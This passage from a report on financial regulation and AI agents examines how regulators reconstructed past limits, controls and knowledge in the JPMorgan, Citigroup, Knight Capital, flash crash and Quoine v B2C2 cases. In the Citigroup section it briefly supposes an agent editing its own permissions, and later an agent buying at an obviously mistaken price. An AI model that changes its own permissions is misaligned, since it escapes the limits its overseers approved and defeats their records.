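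Singapore has gone further in addressing agents by name. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on risk management guidelines for AI, including agents. Under the proposed guidelines, firms would keep an inventory of their AI and apply controls throughout its life, including human oversight, monitoring and change management. In January 2026 Singapore's media and technology authority published a voluntary framework for agents in all sectors, which recommends limiting their access to tools and data.

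| Text | Status | What it contributes on authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCA page on agents, November 2026 | Expectations under existing rules | Establish consents and what the agent may do |
| FCA practice examples, October 2026 | Guidance on existing rules | Governance, accountability and clear limits |
| Mills Review, July 2026 | Recommendations to the FCA | Show a valid, live and properly scoped delegation |
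| FINRA oversight report for 2026 | Suggestions for firms | Track actions and restrict agents |
| US model guidance, 2011 | Supervisory guidance | Document how models work |
| Singapore financial guidelines, November 2025 | Proposal for consultation | Inventory, oversight and change management |

### Objections about cost and duplication

Many brokers ran their business on ordinary databases and kept separate write-once copies only to satisfy Rule 17a-4. Their complaints about this duplication helped to change the rule. The audit-trail option lets them use one system for both purposes, although brokers can keep write-once storage that works.

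The Consolidated Audit Trail, the strongest example for those who worry about cost, is a poor guide to the cost of recording agents' authority. It has cost more than $200 million a year to run, far above early estimates, and brokers also pay for their own reporting. But it collects order events from the whole US market for shares and listed options, and a firm's log of its agents' permissions is tiny by comparison.

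In the UK, the industry's main concern is how much detail the regulator should add to existing rules. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, told the Mills Review that its members wanted clarity on how existing rules apply to specific uses of AI, particularly where unregulated suppliers are involved. Some wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to be based on clearly defined problems and evidence. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports the regulators' technology-neutral approach over new regimes for AI. The main difficulty it identifies is making regulatory support accessible, consistent and practical.

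According to Freshfields, regulated firms also object that general-purpose AI platforms can influence customers in similar ways without the same obligations. Besides being unfair, this creates a practical problem for record-keeping, because the bank may have a complete record of the payment while the assistant's provider holds the only record of what the customer allowed the assistant to do.

If supervisors prescribed a detailed list of fields to record, the list could go out of date quickly, and firms with simple agents would pay for records they don't need. It seems better for supervisors to require that a firm can establish the authority behind a consequential action, and let the firm decide how to keep the records. One bitemporal log of grants, linked to each action, could then meet several supervisors' requirements.

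The exception is information that has to pass between firms. If every platform describes customers' mandates differently, each bank must build and maintain a separate way to read each platform's format. Mills expects the cost of dealing with competing platform standards to fall disproportionately on smaller firms. A common format for mandates and revocations would probably reduce their compliance costs.

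## How financial cases have reconstructed past authority, limits and knowledge

After large trading losses, regulators, legislators and judges have had to work out which limits, controls and software were in place at a past moment, or what somebody knew then. The five cases below involve people or fixed algorithms, not AI agents, and only the first two come close to reconstructing permission in the strict sense.

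| Case | What had to be established | As of when | Is it about permission? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan's "London Whale" | The risk limit and the model that measured risk | Each day of January 2012 | Partly, through a trading unit's limits |
| Citigroup | The blocks and warnings that applied to an order | 08:56 on 2 May 2022 | Partly, and strictly for changes traders made to limits |
| Knight Capital | The code and controls on eight servers | 27 July to 1 August 2012 | Hardly, as it concerns what software could do |
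| The flash crash | Who traded what, and in which order | The afternoon of 6 May 2010 | No |
| Quoine v B2C2 | What a programmer knew | From writing the program to the trades of 19 April 2017 | No, it concerns knowledge |

### JPMorgan changed both the limit and the measurement

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives held by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The press called one of the traders the London Whale because his positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations investigated how the office could keep adding risk in January 2012 when it was already over its limits, and reported in March 2013.

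The main limit was on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan used the loss it expected to exceed on only 5% of days. The subcommittee traced the limit and the model through the month:

| January 2012 | Bank-wide VaR limit | Model used for the office | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 to 19 | $125 million | Old | The bank exceeded its limit four days in a row, mainly because of the office |
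| 23 | Raised to $140 million until 31 January | Old | Chief executive Jamie Dimon approved the increase by email |
| 27 | $140 million | New | The office's own VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million |

The new model did far more to bring the office within its limits than the temporary increase did, although the portfolio hadn't become any safer. Even a perfect history of the limits would not show this. A decision snapshot therefore needs to include the limit, the measured amount and the version of the formula used to calculate that amount. The same would apply to a payments agent that has a limit in pounds but pays invoices in euros, because a different exchange rate can bring a payment within the limit.

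The bank later withdrew the new model. In April it had reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter, and in May it used the old model to restate the average as $129 million. The office's own limit was $95 million, so the April figure was within the limit and the May figure was above it. As with payment B, the earlier figure is for judging people's conduct and the later one is for judging the risk itself.

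The subcommittee had emails, risk reports and recorded telephone calls, but several people close to the trades had left the bank, lived outside the US and declined interviews. It could therefore be more certain about who approved a change than about what the traders were thinking.

A trade that exceeded one of these limits also wasn't forbidden, unlike a payment above the agent's limit. Staff reported the breach, and managers could reduce the position or raise the limit. The office breached its various limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012 and kept trading. An investigator who finds a limit in an agent's records should check what was supposed to happen when the agent reached it.

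### Which blocks let Citigroup's order through

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls stopped most of the orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million.

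In May 2024, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a fine of £27.8 million, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) imposed one of £33.9 million. Both regulators had to establish which controls the order system contained that morning. A hard block cancelled an order, while a soft block produced a warning that the trader could override.

| What the control measured | Hard block on 2 May | Soft block on 2 May |
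| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the whole basket | None | $100 million |
| Value of one order | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Number of shares in one order | 200 million | None listed |
| Order size against the share's average daily trading volume | None for orders sent to the trading algorithms | 30% |

The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode the soft warnings on the other 291 and then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion. The electronic trading system rejected seven of these orders and began trading the remaining 284, worth $189 billion. Its own controls then suspended 242 of those.

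An investigator who read the settings two weeks later would have wrongly concluded that the system should have cancelled everything. On 5 May Citigroup cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and on 13 May it added a hard block at $4 billion for the whole basket. The New York desk's settings would have been just as misleading, because that desk had had a hard block on basket value since May 2013.

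One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup set the threshold at 5% in January 2015 and raised it to 15% in March 2020, when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. JPMorgan's temporary increase had an end date, but Citigroup's emergency increase stayed in force for more than two years. A company that temporarily raises an agent's limit should therefore record an expiry date with the increase.

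The FCA's notice gives 6 May as the date of the return to 5%, and the PRA's gives 5 May. One may have used the day of the decision and the other the day it took effect. The difference doesn't matter for 2 May, but an investigator judging an order from 5 May would have to resolve it.

### What the trader could see

The regulators also reconstructed what the trader's screen showed. One field normally showed the basket's value, but the price feed behind it was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

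A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing price data it showed only that the system couldn't find the value. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list.

If the log had recorded only that the trader overrode the soft warnings, the override would look like a considered decision. A manager who approves an agent's request by clicking through a long list leaves the same kind of entry. For large payments, it makes sense to store what the approver's screen showed, including which parts were visible without scrolling. Even that record may not show what the approver understood, since the final confirmation did show the trader a total of $196 billion.

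Another gap concerned who was responsible for monitoring these orders. The desk that usually did so was on leave, and at 08:48 its duties passed to another desk under what the FCA calls a "general understanding". The second desk had the information it needed, including 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, but didn't escalate them. An informal handover like this is hard to reconstruct for an agent, because the log may show that one agent took over from another but not which powers it took over.

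The regulators fined Citigroup for weak controls, and their findings didn't depend on whether the trader had authority to sell $444 billion of shares. The FCA states that the order was an error, but the blocks would have applied equally to a deliberate order. The case is therefore more useful for reconstructing what an enforcement point applied than for finding out what a principal had granted.

### Changes to limits that nobody had approved

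The PRA found a problem much more relevant to an agent's authority in another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the system's maximum-size limit about 985 times without the approval that the bank's procedure required. They didn't know they needed it. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit.

Replaying those changes would show the limit the system applied, but not the limit the bank had approved. Suppose the approved maximum was $10 million, a trader raised it to $15 million, and the system then quoted for $12 million. The database and the enforcement point would both treat the quote as permitted, even though it broke the bank's procedure. To detect this, an investigator needs a record of who was allowed to change the limit, as well as the record of the changes. An agent that can edit its own permissions would create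 the same problem much faster.

To determine how many quotes were too large, the investigator would have to compare the limit at the time of each quote with the last approved limit. Counting the increases isn't enough, because an increase might only have reversed an earlier cut, leaving the limit at or below the approved level.

Citigroup's records also had the opposite problem, in which an approved change had not taken effect. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that one limit change from a quarterly review was still not in the system six months after the request. The treasurer's form in the running case had a similar delay, but of 12 minutes.

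An outside review in 2022 found that the bank's list of controls gave the wrong threshold for one control, used names that didn't match those in the systems, and omitted two controls in the order system. An investigator who relied on the list instead of checking the systems would have compared orders with the wrong threshold.

A control can also stop working without anyone changing its setting. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technology staff to turn off some duplicate checks, and a software bug turned off three others, including one meant to catch duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when an exchange saw one client's order generating about 600 new orders a second. Staff stopped the orders after 1,066,493 had been generated.

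The monitoring team had seen nothing because the disabled control produced no alerts. A disabled control leaves the same empty log as a working one that no payment has triggered. A company could tell them apart by regularly sending its payment gateway a test payment above the limit and recording the refusal. An investigator would then know the control was working at the time of each test, though not necessarily in between.

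### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker, had the same setting on every server, but it meant something different on one of them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces how Knight's automated order router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight lost over $460 million.

The router ran on eight servers. Knight was adding code for a new programme for small investors. The new code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would activate the new code instead, but a technician did not update one of the servers.

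| Date | State of the code |
| --- | --- |
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | Staff install the new code on seven of the eight servers |
| 1 August 2012, market open | An order marked "yes" runs the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth |
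| Later that morning | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers, and Power Peg starts running there too |

Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares. Removing the new code was meant to fix the problem but made it worse. It also changed which code was live on seven of the servers during the incident.

Recording a single software version for an agent's whole system may therefore be wrong. Large services often run on many machines, and operators commonly update them in stages. Each decision record should identify the machine and the version running on it. Investigators should also be able to find out what each setting meant in that version. If "limit type 2" once meant a limit per payment and now means a limit per day, the stored number alone would mislead them.

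From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders had triggered the emails, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC treats them as a missed opportunity to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

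The emails show when the information reached Knight's staff, but not when anyone understood it. That is enough to criticise Knight's procedures, since a firm should have a way to act on its own error messages, but not to prove that a particular employee knowingly let the orders continue.

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on one account, which held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The unwanted trades began to fill this account, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Staff were supposed to watch positions on a monitoring screen, which didn't show the limits and was slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. For most of the morning, the account's position would therefore be forbidden under the database reading of "permitted" but allowed under the enforcement reading.

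US rules required Knight to keep a written description of its risk controls. A version from September 2011 omitted a major trading group, and one from January 2012 omitted another desk, which Knight didn't add until July. The chief executive's annual certificate confirmed that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' market access. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the reconstruction. The technical account is detailed enough to be a useful model, but it carries less legal weight than a judgment. It also depends on Power Peg being ordinary code that does the same thing each time, which a language model may not do.

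### The flash crash took months to piece together

Knight's servers belonged to one firm, but investigators of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, published a preliminary report within two weeks but took until 30 September to publish their full findings.

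The futures side was quicker to reconstruct because the main contract, the E-mini, traded on a single exchange whose records identified accounts. The preliminary report already described one large seller. For shares, the Consolidated Audit Trail didn't exist yet, so staff had to collect data from separate sources and match them.

The final report described a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The trader had told an algorithm to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how fast it had to sell. As other traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster, finishing in about 20 minutes. The algorithm followed its instructions, so reconstructing its permissions would have revealed nothing wrong.

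Nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao with manipulating E-mini prices, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. The 2010 report hadn't mentioned him. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but his case shows that investigators can have well-organised records and still not know which behaviour to look for.

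The case contains almost nothing about authority. It is most relevant to agents that pass work between companies, where each company may have good records that nobody can match to the other companies' records. The delegation identifier that Mishra and Sharad propose would help only if the companies had agreed on it before the dispute.

### Quoine v B2C2 looks to the programmer's knowledge

In Quoine v B2C2, two computer programs had made trades at an absurd price, and the Singapore courts had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what moment.

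B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with software that one of B2C2's founders had written. The software normally set prices from other orders on the exchange, but the founder had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case it couldn't find enough orders. On 19 April 2017 an error at Quoine stopped the flow of new orders. The exchange's system then forced some customers to buy ether from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

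Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known. Under Singapore law, a court can set aside a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew about the mistake. It can sometimes also do so if the other side should have known and behaved unfairly. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when the software made them.

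In 2019, the trial judge reasoned that the programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Because they did only what their programmer had told them to, what mattered was what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The judge accepted that the programmer had chosen the fallback price for legitimate reasons and hadn't expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

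In 2020 a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed about the contract but extended the period in which the programmer's knowledge mattered, so that it ran from the writing of the program until the contract was made. Otherwise, a programmer who discovered a fault and kept the software running to profit from it could rely on having been innocent when writing the code.

One appeal judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. Under his approach, a court doesn't have to work out what the programmer was thinking, but it can judge a trade by what somebody would have thought after it was complete.

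The case also depended on which terms applied. Quoine relied on a clause, published on its website in March 2017, that let it cancel trades at "aberrant" prices. The trial judge held that the clause wasn't part of the contract because Quoine hadn't given B2C2 proper notice of the change. As in Facebook v. Power Ventures, publishing the terms without notice was not enough.

### How far the reasoning reaches AI agents

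The trial judge left open how the law should treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own. The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model because there may be no equivalent of the B2C2 programmer. One company trains the model, another writes the agent's instructions, and a user sets the task. Perhaps no one wrote down the price the agent offers, or any rule that produces it.

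It made sense to ask about B2C2's programmer because he had chosen the fallback price and could explain why. Determinism seems to matter less. A developer can, in principle, make a language model give the same output for the same input by removing random choices, but still wouldn't know how it would respond to millions of possible inputs. A simple program that picks one of two known prices at random isn't deterministic, but its programmer knows both possible results.

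The Court of Appeal's longer period is easier to apply to AI agents. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 1,000 laptops at £10 each after the seller's pricing system fails. The agent's developers may never have thought about such a price. But if the agent had made two similar purchases the week before and staff had received complaints, a court could ask why staff left it running. The useful records would be earlier incident reports, test results, alerts and the dates when people read them, as well as the agent's instructions.

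The agent's own text would be harder to assess. Suppose the model wrote "this price is probably a mistake" before placing the order. If an employee read this in time, the employee's knowledge would matter in the usual way. If nobody saw it, the majority's approach gives no clear reason to treat it as the company's knowledge, since software isn't a legal person. A court might still use the text as evidence that the mistake was obvious, which would matter more under Mance's approach.

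Quoine v B2C2 isn't binding outside Singapore, and nobody disputed that B2C2's software was permitted to trade. For payment B, the court's reasoning could help decide whether the people who configured the gateway should have expected a five-minute-old limit to cause trouble, but it couldn't establish what the limit was.
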